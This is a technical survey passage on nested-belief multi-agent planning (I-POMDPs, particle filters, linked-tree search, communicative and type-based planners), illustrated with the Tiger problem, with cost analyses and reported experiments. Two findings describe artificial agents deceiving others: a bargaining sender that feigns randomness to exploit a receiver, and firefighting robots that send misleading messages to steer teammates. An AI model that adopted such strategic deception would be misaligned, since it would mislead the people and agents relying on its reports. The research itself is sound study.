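The level-0 agent gives every creak the same weight. The level-1 agent knows that after one growl no player's belief can exceed 0.85, so a creak at step 2 must be a false alarm. By step 3 the other player has heard two growls, which agree with probability 0.745, and a creak at that point almost certainly means a door was opened.

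Levels 1 and 2 disagree at step 4 because they differ about how the other player interpreted an earlier creak. Suppose the other player heard a false creak at step 2. A level-0 player takes the creak seriously, so even two matching growls raise its belief to only 0.896. It therefore listens at step 3 and may open a door at step 4. A level-1 player dismisses the creak and opens a door at step 3 if its growls matched. If they disagreed, it keeps listening, and one more growl cannot raise its belief above 0.9. The level-2 agent therefore knows that nobody opens a door at step 4, and it ignores a creak from that step.

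Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi computed full plans for a level-1 agent that starts with no information about the other player's belief. With one step left, its expected reward equals that of an agent using a fixed noise rate. With two steps left, the level-1 agent does better because it accounts for the other player's shrinking horizon. With three steps left, its advantage grows because it also tracks the other player's belief. After one growl from the left and silence, it predicts that the other player will listen with probability 0.966, while the fixed-noise agent still uses 0.8.

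The level-1 plan also uses creaks in a way that the noise model does not. An agent that is fairly sure of the tiger's position and then hears a creak may later open either door, even the one it first thought dangerous. The creak suggests that the tiger has just moved and that the other player, knowing nothing about the new position, will keep listening for the next two steps. Two matching growls are then enough for the agent to open a door. These gains depend on the other player planning as the model predicts.

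### The interactive particle filter

In the Tiger problem, a level-1 belief requires a probability curve over the other player's belief, which can be any value between 0 and 1. A level-2 belief is a distribution over such curves, which can have any shape. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, prove that no computable level-2 belief can assign a probability to every possible curve. They instead approximate nested beliefs with samples, using a method they call the interactive particle filter.

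Each particle is a guess at the physical state together with a model of the other agent, and the belief inside that model may itself be a set of particles. To update a set of $N$ particles after an action and an observation, the filter does the following for each one:

1. Solve the other agent's model and sample an action from the result.
2. Sample the next physical state.
3. Make a copy of the particle for every observation the other agent might have received, and update the other agent's belief in each copy. Above level 1, this means running the whole filter again on the particles inside the model.
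4. Give each copy a weight: the probability of the other agent's observation multiplied by the probability of the planning agent's own.

The filter then draws $N$ particles from all the copies in proportion to their weights. In step 3, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz try every observation for the other agent because a small sample tends to miss the beliefs that follow from unlikely observations. Sampling one observation would take less computation.

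They compared the filter with a method that evaluates the belief on an evenly spaced grid of interactive states. The table gives the time each method took for one belief update in the two-player Tiger problem on a desktop computer of the time. The grid had as many points as the filter had particles.

| Method | 500 particles or points | 1,000 particles or points |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, particle filter | 0.15 seconds | 0.33 seconds |
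| Level 1, grid | 22 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Level 2, particle filter | 2 min 23 s | 11 min 41 s |
| Level 2, grid | 34 min 40 s | 77 min 3 s |

The filter's beliefs approached the exact ones as the number of particles grew, but level 2 needed considerably more particles for the same accuracy. Plans based on the filter's beliefs were also close to optimal. For three steps of the Tiger problem at level 1, the worst plan computed with 1,000 particles earned 2.8 points less than the best possible plan. The theoretical bound on this loss is 78 points, and Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz could not derive a useful bound above level 1.

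The filter reduces the computation needed to track beliefs, but not the number of possible futures. Planning four steps ahead in the Tiger problem took 19 minutes, and planning five steps ran out of memory. When the planner sampled the planning agent's future observations instead of considering all six, it reached seven steps in 12 minutes. In a larger problem with 36 states, a drone searches nine sectors for a target that may move to avoid it. Planning three steps ahead in this problem took 21 minutes with 100 particles, and planning four steps took two hours even with sampled observations.

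In all these tests, the experimenters drew the other agent's starting belief from the planning agent's own belief about it and computed that agent's policy with the same algorithm. The planning agent's model of the other agent was therefore correct. The results show how closely the filter approximates nested planning, but not whether nested models predict agents that plan differently.

### How the number of particles grows

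Suppose there are $K$ other agents and every belief at every level consists of $N$ particles. A level-$l$ belief has $N$ particles, each of which contains $K$ models, one for each other agent. Each of those models contains a belief with another $N$ particles, so every level down multiplies the number by $KN$. After $l$ levels, the innermost beliefs contain

$$N \times (KN)^l = N^{l+1}K^l$$

particles. With 100 particles, one other agent and two levels of nesting, that is a million. A second other agent makes it four million.

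Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz get a smaller number, $(KN)^l$, which is 10,000 in the same example, because they count models to solve instead of particles and store each level-0 belief exactly, as a list of probabilities. In the Tiger problem such a list needs only one number, so 100 particles would be wasteful. The count of one million applies when there are too many physical states to list, so level 0 needs particles as well. Solving even 10,000 models takes a lot of computation, because each one is a planning problem.

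The measured times roughly match this growth, with $N$ at level 1 and $N^2$ at level 2. When the number of particles doubled, the level-1 update took 2.2 times as long and the level-2 update took 4.9 times as long. With 1,000 particles, the level-2 update took about 2,100 times as long as the level-1 update.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz suggest using fewer particles at deeper levels, which are less likely to affect the decision. They calculate that if each level has a fraction $r$ of the particles in the level above, the total is at most $N/(1-r)$, or 200 for $N = 100$ and $r = 0.5$. That total holds only if all the particles at one level share a single set of particles at the next. In their filter, each particle has its own set, so halving at each level only reduces the original million particles to $100 \times 50 \times 25 = 125{,}000$.

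A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids this growth by representing all agents' beliefs together as one point in a low-dimensional space, but its model includes only what each agent believes about the world and leaves out beliefs about beliefs.

### What nesting offers

Game theorists usually analyse such problems by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi see two drawbacks in using equilibria to control an agent. A game may have several equilibria, with no clear way to choose among them, and an equilibrium does not specify what to do if another agent deviates from it. An I-POMDP agent avoids both problems because it plans the best response to what it expects the others to do.

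Unlike the two radio stations, the agent also needs no joint plan agreed in advance, so it can work alone among unfamiliar agents with different goals. But it needs a starting belief about their models, and its predictions can be no better than the models it considers. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) still names I-POMDPs as the way to model deeper levels in methods that infer other agents' goals from their behaviour.

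### Choosing the level

A deeper model of another agent's reasoning is not always better. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of agents driven by large language models. In one game, both agents repeatedly choose between A and B and score only when their choices differ. A level-0 agent ignores its partner's reasoning, a level-1 agent assumes its partner is at level 0, and a level-2 agent assumes its partner is at level 1.

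When the agents could remember only the previous round, pairs one level apart earned the maximum of 75 points and all other pairs earned 0. For instance, two level-1 agents each expect the other to make the same default choice, so both switch away from it and collide again. In a cooking task, pairs one level apart averaged 44 to 51 steps, while the others averaged between 84 and the 100-step limit. The state was fully visible in these games, so uncertainty about the world does not explain the failures.

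In a competitive setting, an agent with shallower nested beliefs can lose out to one with deeper ones. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates a 12-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender offers part of a sum of money, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver considers two kinds of sender, one that makes random offers and one that tries to keep as much as it can. It refuses low offers from the second kind to get higher ones, but accepts any offer from the first, since refusing cannot influence random offers.

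A sender that models the receiver's beliefs can exploit this. It opens with a generous offer, which a greedy sender is unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. Because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer, the receiver doesn't treat the low ones as evidence against randomness. Depending on its preferences, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

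Giving the receiver one more level would stop this sender, but not a sender that also had one more level. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that every finite level has this problem. An agent that could model every possible opponent would have to model opponents that model it in full, which leads to a contradiction like the one behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

Researchers have proposed several ways to handle the choice of level. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz compare the level to the amount of detail in any POMDP, where the solution is optimal for the detail that the modeller included. That is true, but it doesn't help the modeller choose a level. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent models a partner at each of levels 0, 1 and 2, tracks how well each model predicts the real partner's actions, and uses that record to choose which prediction to follow. They report that it coordinates well with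 different kinds of partner.

An agent can also treat the other agent's level as another unknown to infer. In *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs*, Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2018) extend the interactive particle filter to learn the other agent's level and frame as well as its belief. In an earlier version, they tried to recover eight unknown parameters of the other Tiger player, including its hearing accuracy and rewards. After 50 steps, most of the 2,000 particles were close to the true values. But one NIPS (2018) reviewer considered the later paper's results "rather inconclusive" and noted that it lacked standard baselines.

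Alon and colleagues' receiver checks whether the sender's behaviour matches what its models predict, without trying to identify the deeper opponent. If the mismatch is too large, it stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy, such as refusing to play on. The threat of refusal makes exploitation less profitable, and in simulations the two sides divided the money more equally.

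### Where level 0 comes from

Every higher level of nesting depends on an assumption about how an agent acts when it does not model other agents. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's noise rate of 0.1 follows from assuming that all beliefs are equally likely. In the interactive particle filter, level-0 agents expect each of the three actions with equal probability. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), a simplified version of the framework, also starts from random actions.

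These choices change how a creak affects a level-0 player with a belief of 0.97. At the 0.1 rate, its belief falls to 0.64 before it counts the growl. If it expects all three actions equally often, the belief falls to 0.52. In the particle filter's version, the belief falls to 0.66 whether or not there was a creak, because that version averages the probabilities of the tiger moving separately from those of the sounds and so loses the connection between a creak and an open door.

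For a level-1 agent, the effect depends on when it hears its first creak. If that happens at step 3, the agent assigns probability 0.97 or 0.98 to a door having opened, whichever of the three level-0 players it imagines. If it happens at step 4, the probability is 0.82 when the agent imagines a player with the 0.1 rate, and 0 when it imagines the particle filter's player, which ignores false creaks and so never delays opening.

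An agent can hedge by including several level-0 models in its belief and updating their probabilities based on the other player's behaviour. This helps only if at least one of the models is roughly right.

### Exact solutions

With unlimited nesting, a planner can only approach the optimal action by computing more and more levels. Finite nesting removes that problem but still leaves infinitely many possible beliefs for the other agent. Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006) found that a planner can group models of the other agent that lead to the same behaviour and treat each group as a single state. This makes the interactive state space finite, and they used this method to solve the two-player Tiger problem exactly.

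With one step left, the other player's beliefs fall into three groups. The player opens the left door if its belief is below 0.1, opens the right door if its belief is above 0.9, and listens otherwise. More steps require more groups, because players that act alike now may act differently later. With three steps left and the fixed noise rate, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's solution divides the beliefs into seven intervals, each with its own plan.

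## Tree search at every nesting level, and what each level costs

Grouping models by behaviour works for the Tiger problem because the problem is small, with two states and, in this case, three steps. In larger problems, the planner has to sample. It can do this directly with tree search, predicting another agent by running the search that agent would run.

### A search inside every simulated step

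Suppose a level-1 planner uses POMCP in the two-player Tiger problem. Each particle contains the tiger's position and the other player's belief. When a simulation reaches the other player's next move, the planner runs a level-0 search from that belief and passes the recommended action to the simulator along with its own. It has to search again at the next simulated step, because the other player has heard another growl and has a new belief. A level-2 planner does the same with level-1 searches, each of which starts its own level-0 searches.

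Let $M$ be the number of simulations in each search, $D$ the number of steps in each simulation and $K$ the number of other agents. A level-0 search takes $MD$ simulated steps. At level $l$, each of those steps also needs $K$ searches one level down, so the total is

$$C_l = MD\,(1 + K\,C_{l-1}) \approx (MD)^{l+1}K^l$$

With 1,000 simulations of 10 steps each and one other agent, each extra nesting level multiplies the work by 10,000. The times in the table are for a simulator that runs a million steps per second.

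| Level | Simulated steps per decision | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^4$ | 0.01 seconds |
| 1 | $10^8$ | 100 seconds |
| 2 | $10^{12}$ | 11.6 days |

A second other agent would make the level-2 search take four times as long. If the game ends at a fixed time, the inner searches get shorter as the simulation approaches the end, which reduces the level-2 total to about $2.2 \times 10^{11}$ steps. Choosing one action would still take two and a half days.

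The formula has the same form as the count of nested particles, $N^{l+1}K^l$, because in both cases everything at one level needs its own copy of the level below. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz found the same exponential growth in the number of models to solve. Search adds the factor $D$ because it has to predict the other agent at every step of every simulation, whereas a particle filter updates the nested beliefs once for each real step. Looking further ahead therefore increases the work more at deeper levels. Doubling the horizon doubles the work of a level-0 search and multiplies that of a level-2 search by eight.

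### Shorter inner searches

The simplest way to save time is to give the inner searches fewer simulations, but this makes the predictions worse, and the errors do not average out.

Suppose the other Tiger player compares only immediate rewards and has heard one growl from the left. It should listen, because opening the right door has an expected reward of −6.5. An inner search that tries the right door ten times has a probability of $0.85^{10}$, or about 0.20, of finding the prize every time, in which case it wrongly predicts that the player will open the door. The fixed-noise model also has the other player open a door with probability 0.2, so here the inner search is no more accurate than the noise it was supposed to replace. With 100 tries the error rate falls to about 6%, and with 1,000 it is negligible.

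The planner could instead save time in the outer search. The table shows three ways to divide 10,000 tries for evaluating the plan to listen twice and then open a door if the growls agree. The plan's value is +2.7 if the other player listens in both steps and −5.75 if that player opens a door in the second.

| Outer simulations | Inner tries in each | Wrong predictions | Average estimate | Standard error |
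|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 20% | +1.1 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 6% | +2.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | almost none | +2.7 | 5.2 |

The first division's estimate varies little but is centered on the wrong value, while the third's is right on average but very noisy. The first two divisions are about equally accurate overall. More outer simulations would reduce the noise in any division, but the first would still settle at +1.1 because the planner would evaluate the plan against a player that opens doors too early.

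*Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (2018) studies this division of effort in a larger setting. A chaser with a 45-degree field of view, which buildings can block, looks for a runner on a map of Bremen, Germany. Each agent simulates the other's plans to form its own. The experiments measure how the division of computation among the levels changes the variance of the estimated values, and how often the chaser detects the runner under simpler and more complex models.

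### Assuming that the other agents see the state

The recursion takes a lot of computation because the other agent can hold infinitely many beliefs, and each new one requires a new search. If the other agent could see the state, its action would depend only on the state, so the planner could compute one action per state and store them in a table. I-POMDP Lite, the simplified framework that starts from random actions at level 0, assumes that the other agent can see the state.

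Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, call the model behind the tables a nested MDP, since a POMDP with a visible state is a Markov decision process (MDP). At level 0, an agent assumes that the other acts at random and computes its best action in every state. At level $k$, it assumes that the other reasons at some lower level and predicts

$$\hat\pi^k(s,a_j) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} p(i)\,\pi^i(s,a_j)$$

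where $\pi^i(s,a_j)$ is the probability that a level-$i$ agent takes action $a_j$ in state $s$, and $p(i)$ is the probability that the other agent reasons at level $i$. Without better information, all lower levels get the same probability.

To predict the other agent at level 2, the planner needs three tables: two for the other agent, at levels 0 and 1, and one for the level-0 agent that the level-1 version assumes it is facing. Each further level adds two tables, and the planner computes each table only once. Computing them takes time proportional to $kh|S|^2$, where $k$ is the nesting level, $h$ is the horizon and $|S|$ is the number of states, so the time grows linearly with $k$.

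The planning agent still cannot see the state, so it keeps an ordinary belief over physical states, looks up the other agent's probable action in each state, and solves the resulting POMDP. Hoang and Low do this with a set $B$ of sampled beliefs, and the total time is proportional to $h|S|(k|S| + |B|^2)$. With 10 states and 100 sampled beliefs, the second term is 10,000 and each extra level adds 10 to the first, so deeper nesting takes almost no extra time. In their measurements with a horizon of 10, the nesting level made little difference to the total time.

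The number of states now matters more because the planner has to consider pairs of states at every step. With 88,000 states, it must consider 7.7 billion pairs, unless most transitions are impossible and it can skip them.

### When the assumption holds

Hoang and Low prove that assuming the other agent sees the full state changes its estimated values only slightly if its sensors and actions are nearly perfect. The proof covers level 0, and they conjecture that the predicted actions will also be close to the real ones.

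The Tiger problem does not meet this condition. A player that sees the tiger opens the prize door at every step, and the tiger then moves to a random side. A planner that expects this uses each growl as evidence about the current step only, so its belief never rises above 0.85 and it listens forever. Silence does not change this expectation, because the planner's model gives the other player no chance of listening. If the real player also starts by listening, the planner misses an expected reward of 6.7 for opening a door after two matching growls.

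The sensors were better in Hoang and Low's own tests. Two players competed in a zero-sum game with 10 states, 3 actions and 8 observations. The researchers compared I-POMDP Lite with an I-POMDP planner that considers only the beliefs the opponent can reach from a given list of starting beliefs. Each planner faced two level-0 opponents, one with the same limited sensors and one that saw the state. The scores are averages over 1,000 games of 40 steps.

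| Planner | Steps ahead | Opponent with limited sensors | Opponent that sees the state | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP, level 1 | 2 | 13.3 | −37.9 | 177 seconds |
| I-POMDP, level 1 | 3 | out of memory | out of memory | over 10 hours |
| I-POMDP Lite | 1 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0.02 seconds |
| I-POMDP Lite | 3 | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.45 seconds |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 17.4 | 24.7 | 24 seconds |

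The I-POMDP planner ran out of memory because looking one step further ahead raised its number of interactive states from 66,110 to about 1.6 million. The number grew 24-fold because the opponent's 3 actions and 8 observations can combine in 24 ways.

The I-POMDP planner's model is correct for the opponent with limited sensors, yet I-POMDP Lite scored at least as well. Hoang and Low attribute this partly to I-POMDP Lite looking further ahead, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because it did no worse with only one step of lookahead. In a second version of the game with more informative observations, I-POMDP Lite scored 11.2 with one step of lookahead, while the I-POMDP planner scored 5.7 with two.

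Their other explanation is that overestimating an opponent's sensors is a safer mistake than underestimating them. The −37.9 result supports this, as does a test in which the opponent saw the true state only some of the time. The more often the opponent saw it, the worse the I-POMDP planner performed and the larger I-POMDP Lite's advantage became. But these games were purely competitive, and in the Tiger problem the same overestimate makes the planner wait unnecessarily.

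Hoang and Low also prove that the loss from wrong predictions is at most proportional to the largest error in any predicted probability. The guarantee is very loose. In their first game, it allows an error of one percentage point to cause a loss of about 550 times the largest single reward, although a whole game can earn at most 20 times that reward.

### One tree for each level

In 2022, Jonathon Schwartz, Ruijia Zhou and Hanna Kurniawati introduced Interactive Nested Tree Monte-Carlo Planning (I-NTMCP), which keeps the other agent's observations limited without starting a new search for every prediction. The planner builds a sequence of linked trees, one for each nesting level (Schwartz, 2023, *Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems*). Each tree stores an approximately optimal policy for an agent at that level.

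A level-2 planner for the Tiger problem would have three trees. The top one belongs to the planning agent, the middle one to the other player at level 1, and the bottom one to the planning agent as a level-1 player imagines it, at level 0. Using linked trees, one simulation in the top tree could run as follows:

1. Draw a particle that contains the tiger's position and the other player's history.
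2. Choose the planning agent's action in the top tree with the UCT rule.
3. Find the other player's history in the middle tree and take the action that the search there favours.
4. Give both actions to the simulator, which returns the next state and an observation for each player.
5. Add each player's action and observation to its own history, and repeat from step 2.

Simulations in the middle tree would use the bottom tree in the same way, and those in the bottom tree would draw the other player's actions at random. If each tree gets $M$ simulations, the total is about $(l+1)MD$ steps. The level-2 search that took $10^{12}$ steps would then take about 30,000.

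Linked trees reduce computation by sharing search results between simulations. In the naive recursion, two simulations in which the other player listens and hears a growl from the left each start a separate search for that player's next action. With linked trees, both look up the same node, and every earlier simulation through that node has improved its estimates. The node's particles also serve as the other player's belief after that history, so the planner does not need a separate nested belief inside every particle. Those nested beliefs made the interactive particle filter require so much computation.

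The quality of a lookup depends on the node it finds. With three actions and six observations, the other player has 324 possible histories after two steps and 104,976 after four. A tree built from 1,000 simulations contains only a small fraction of the longer histories, so the planner falls back on a simple policy for the rest. Its predictions therefore get worse further ahead.

The planning agent's own tree also shrinks faster than the others. After a real step, the agent knows what it did and heard, so it keeps one branch out of 18. It does not know what the other agent heard, so the lower trees must keep every history that the planning agent's belief still allows. Schwartz says I-NTMCP saves computation by concentrating on the parts of the other agent's model that matter most for the current belief. This helps most when the planning agent has a good idea of what the other agent has seen.

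In the experiments, I-NTMCP found substantially better policies than I-POMDP Lite, in the best case more than 50 times faster. It also planned effectively in a problem with over 88,000 states. Schwartz's published code, *i-ntmcp*, lists two test games: Runner-Chaser, played on grids of several sizes, and Pursuit-Evasion, in which an evader tries to reach a goal before a pursuer spots it. Part of the speedup comes from planning online, since I-POMDP Lite computes a policy for many beliefs in advance and I-NTMCP computes only the next action. An agent that plays the same game thousands of times could spread I-POMDP Lite's planning time over all those games.

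Schwartz's thesis, *Towards Scalable Planning in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Environments*, reports that I-NTMCP plans effectively at deeper levels than was possible before. However, I-NTMCP assumes that the other agent reasons at one specific level, so a level-2 planner always expects a level-1 agent.

### Messages and the level-0 agent

Nested models should help an agent decide what to tell another agent, because the value of a message depends on how it changes the listener's belief. The communicative I-POMDP (CI-POMDP) adds messages to the framework. At each step, an agent chooses an action and a message to send, and sending the message may reduce its reward. The agent treats the messages it receives as additional observations.

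In this framework, no agent would send a message. A level-0 agent does not model other agents as having beliefs or intentions, so it ignores what they tell it. A level-1 agent believes its listeners are at level 0, so it sees no benefit in sending messages. It also expects to receive none, since a level-0 agent has no reason to send them. A level-2 agent believes its listeners are at level 1 and neither send nor expect messages, so it sends none either, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level.

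The repair has to be made at level 0. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz, who developed the CI-POMDP, lets level-0 agents act as "literal listeners" and "literal speakers". A literal listener mixes what it hears into its belief without considering why the speaker said it. A literal speaker sometimes states its own belief honestly, to no one in particular. A level-1 agent then has a reason to speak, because it expects its words to change what the listener does.

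Kakarlapudi, Anil and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Communication in Open Multiagent Systems*, adapt this repair to agents that can leave and return. Their test problem is a team of robots fighting wildfires. A robot that runs out of suppressant has to stop and recharge, and the others cannot see that it has gone. They may infer this when a fire keeps growing, but by then they have lost time. Each robot can therefore report that it has suppressant, is nearly out or is out, or it can stay silent.

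A level-0 robot translates each message directly into a predicted action. It predicts that a robot reporting that it has suppressant will fight the largest fire, one reporting that it is nearly out will fight a smaller fire, and one reporting that it is out will do nothing. If it receives no message, it considers all actions equally likely. Level-1 robots assume that level-0 robots report their supply honestly 95% of the time.

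### Searching over actions and messages

Kakarlapudi and colleagues' planner, CI-POMCP-PFO, builds on one from *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019). The earlier planner applies tree search to I-POMDP Lite and looks up the neighbours' actions in precomputed policies. CI-POMCP-PFO models more complex neighbours, which also plan under limited observations and send messages. It can predict their actions by the naive recursion, starting a search one level down for each neighbour.

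Messages make the tree much wider. With two actions, four messages, two observations and three neighbours, an agent has 8 combinations of action and message. Each can lead to $2 \times 4^3 = 128$ combinations of an observation and three incoming messages. One step therefore has 1,024 branches, compared with 4 if nobody communicates, and a search with 1,000 simulations cannot visit them all.

Because there are so many branches, CI-POMCP-PFO carries a set of weighted particles through every simulation, as PFT-DPW does. This improves the beliefs but multiplies the number of predictions, since each particle contains its own model of every neighbour.

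Kakarlapudi and colleagues used 1,000 simulations, a horizon of 10 and 50 particles in their experiments, or about 500,000 particle steps per decision. If each step started a level-0 search of the same size, modelling one neighbour would take $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ steps, or almost three days at a million steps per second. They instead computed the level-0 policies beforehand and planned at level 1, so their results show how messages affect level-1 planning but do not test the full recursion.

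The experiments compared the planner with a version that could not communicate, in three situations and across 50 runs of 15 steps each. Putting out a fire earned 20 to 300 points, depending on its size, and letting one burn out lost points.

| Situation | What the fires required | Effect of messages on reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two robots, each with a small fire of its own, and a shared fire that needs both | Significantly higher |
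| 2 | Three robots, two fires that need two robots each, and one that needs all three | Significantly lower |
| 3 | Larger fires, with ground robots and helicopters | Significantly higher |

In the first situation, silent robots put out their own small fires before the shared one, while robots that exchanged messages started with the shared fire, which was worth more. In the third situation, messages helped the robots work together on the largest fire.

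In the second situation, messages encouraged more robots to start with the largest fire. The robots failed whenever one of the three ran out of suppressant or switched to another fire, and the smaller fires burned out in the meantime. The silent robots went for the smaller fires first and did better. Better coordination was harmful here because the plan the robots coordinated on was unlikely to succeed.

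The robots did not always tell the truth. At first they mostly reported having suppressant, which was accurate. Later, their messages matched their chosen actions more closely than their remaining suppressant. Kakarlapudi and colleagues conclude that the robots sent whatever they expected to produce the response they wanted. This made sense within each robot's model, where the listener was at level 0 and took messages literally. But the real listeners were also at level 1, and they assumed that reports were honest 95% of the time.

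When sending a message carried a larger penalty, the robots sent fewer messages, and their rewards did not fall significantly.

### What an extra level buys

Suppose a planner has time for $10^8$ simulated steps per decision, with a horizon of 10 and one other agent. The table shows how many simulations each search or tree can have.

| Level | Naive recursion | One tree for each level |
|---|---|---|
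| 0 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 2 | 46 | 3,300,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 2,500,000 |

With the naive recursion, a planner that moves from level 1 to level 2 has only 46 simulations for choosing its own action, and it predicts the other agent from equally small searches. In the Tiger problem, predictions based on ten tries of a door were wrong a fifth of the time. The level-2 model would have to be much better to make up for this. With linked trees, the same step reduces the number of simulations by only a third, so the number of simulations is no longer the main reason to stop at level 1.

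The evidence that a deeper model predicts better is strongest for the step from level 0 to level 1. In the Tiger problem, this step lets the planning agent recognize that an early creak must be a false alarm. Hoang and Low tested nested MDPs at a simulated junction, where the planner's car had to cross another car's path without colliding. Over 800 crossings, level-1 and level-2 planners had lower average penalties for delays and accidents than a level-0 planner that treated the other driver as noise.

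That test provides little evidence about the step from level 1 to level 2. The other driver was a script that assumed the planner's car moved at random and chose actions unlikely to cause a crash. A level-1 planner expects an agent of roughly this kind, so a second level had nothing to add. In the Tiger example with a single creak, levels 1 and 2 disagreed substantially at only one of the three steps. Kakarlapudi and colleagues describe levels 1 and 2 as the usual choices.

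Models of people have to allow for different nesting levels. In a repeated trust game, one player decides how much money to hand over, and the other decides how much to return. Their choices depend on how much they care about fairness, how much they believe their partner cares about it, what they think their partner believes about them, and how many rounds ahead they plan. An I-POMDP can represent all of this but is very hard to solve exactly. A variant of Monte Carlo tree search can approximate the solution, which makes it practical to compare players with different beliefs and planning horizons.

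Deeper planning is also less useful if the other agent does not reason as the model assumes. Schwartz and colleagues found that more search time does not reliably help when the model of the other agent is wrong. A planner could instead use the extra computation to consider several models of the other agent at the same level. Considering ten level-0 models takes at most ten times as much computation as considering one, while adding a level to the naive recursion takes 10,000 times as much. If the planner already has a policy for each model, it can predict the agent's actions without any inner search.

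## Replacing nested reasoning with a set of known policies

In type-based planning, the planner starts with a set of policies, called types, one for each kind of agent it might meet. Each type gives the probability of each action after any history. The planner does not know which type it faces, so it keeps a belief over the types and updates it as the game goes on.

The approach comes largely from research on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with teammates it has never met. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a benchmark for cooperation between language-model agents, traces the problem to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken and its formal definition to Stone and colleagues in 2010. The agent cannot agree on a plan beforehand or control its teammates, but it can assume that they want to cooperate. According to *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), it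 also starts with a list, which may be incomplete, of teammates and their possible types.

Early planners for ad hoc teamwork used tree search but required the state and the teammates' actions to be observable. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) doesn't assume an observable state, and trains a single agent to act among others that each follow one of a fixed number of policies. POTMMCP uses planning in the same setting, and the other agents may be opponents as well as teammates.

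### The other agent's policy as a hidden fact

To predict what agent $j$ will do, the planning agent $i$ needs to know the state $s$, the policy $\pi_j$ that $j$ follows, and the history $h_j$ that $j$ has seen. If all three count as part of the hidden state, the game becomes a POMDP for the planning agent. When it takes action $a_i$, the probability that $j$ takes $a_j$, the state changes to $s'$ and $j$ observes $o_j$ is

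$$\pi_j(a_j\mid h_j)\;T(s,a,s')\;O_j(s',a,o_j)$$

where $a$ is the joint action. Agent $j$'s history then grows by $a_j$ and $o_j$, while its policy stays the same.

An I-POMDP also adds the other agent to the hidden state, but it represents that agent by a belief and a planning problem that the planner has to solve. Here a history replaces the belief, and a finished policy replaces the planning problem. A type can still reason in a sophisticated way. For example, a level-1 Tiger player with a known starting belief follows a fixed rule, so its policy can be one of the types. The nested reasoning then happens once, before the game, instead of inside every simulation.

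The planner approximates its belief with particles, each holding a state, a policy for the other agent and a history. After a real step, it updates the particles by rejection sampling, drawing the other agent's action from each particle's policy. Policies that predict the observations badly then appear in fewer particles, so the belief about the other agent's type improves without a separate calculation.

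Suppose the other player in the Tiger problem is equally likely to be patient, opening a door after two matching growls, or hasty, opening one after its first growl. The planning agent listens and hears a growl from the left, then listens again and hears a creak from the right. A patient player would not have opened a door yet, so the creak would have to be a false alarm, which has probability 0.05. A hasty player has probably also heard a growl from the left and opened the right door, so the creak has probability 0.68. The agent's belief that the other player is hasty rises from 0.5 to 0.93. Its belief that the tiger is on the left falls from 0.85 to 0.52 before it counts the second growl, because a hasty player would have just sent the tiger to a random side by opening a door. The earlier level-1 planner would have ignored this creak.

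### A payoff table for choosing replies

PUCT searches well only if a good policy suggests actions, and training such a policy for every new set of types would take a lot of computation. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* uses the types themselves to suggest actions instead. If all agents have the same role, as in traffic, the planning agent could follow any of the types too. If the roles differ, it needs a separate set of policies for its own role.

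Before planning, the researchers simulate 1,000 episodes for every pairing of policies and record the average returns in a payoff table $U$. Five policies give at most 25 pairings, and each episode takes less than a second, so the table takes under seven hours to fill even if the episodes run one at a time. Adding a type later requires simulating only the pairings that involve it.

The rule-based drivers in a later study by Schwartz and colleagues show what such a table contains. All the drivers take the shortest route to their destination, but they differ in how close another car must be before they stop. A cautious driver stops for any car in view, a reckless driver never stops, and a moderate driver is in between. Reaching the destination earns about 1 point and crashing loses 1.

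| Planning agent drives | Return against a cautious driver | Weight | Return against a reckless driver | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautiously | 0.60 | 22.1% | 0.71 | 34.0% |
| Moderately | 0.51 | 15.4% | 0.83 | 54.9% |
| Recklessly | 0.86 | 62.5% | 0.43 | 11.1% |

The weights come from the meta-policy, which converts the table into advice about how to respond to each type:

$$\sigma(\pi_i\mid\pi_j)=\frac{e^{U(\pi_i,\pi_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{\pi}e^{U(\pi,\pi_j)/\tau}}$$

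The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour the best reply. At $\tau = 0.25$, the value used in the main experiments and in the table above, an extra 0.25 points of return multiplies a policy's weight by about 2.7. The meta-policy almost always picks the best reply when $\tau$ is close to zero, and gives every policy nearly the same weight when $\tau$ is very large.

Always picking the best reply would be risky because the table records returns from the start of an episode. For example, driving recklessly may be the best way to start against a cautious driver but a bad idea once both cars are inside the junction.

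### From the table to the search

POTMMCP builds its tree on the planning agent's histories, as POMCP does. One simulation runs as follows:

1. Draw a particle from the root belief. It contains a state, a policy for the other agent and that agent's history.
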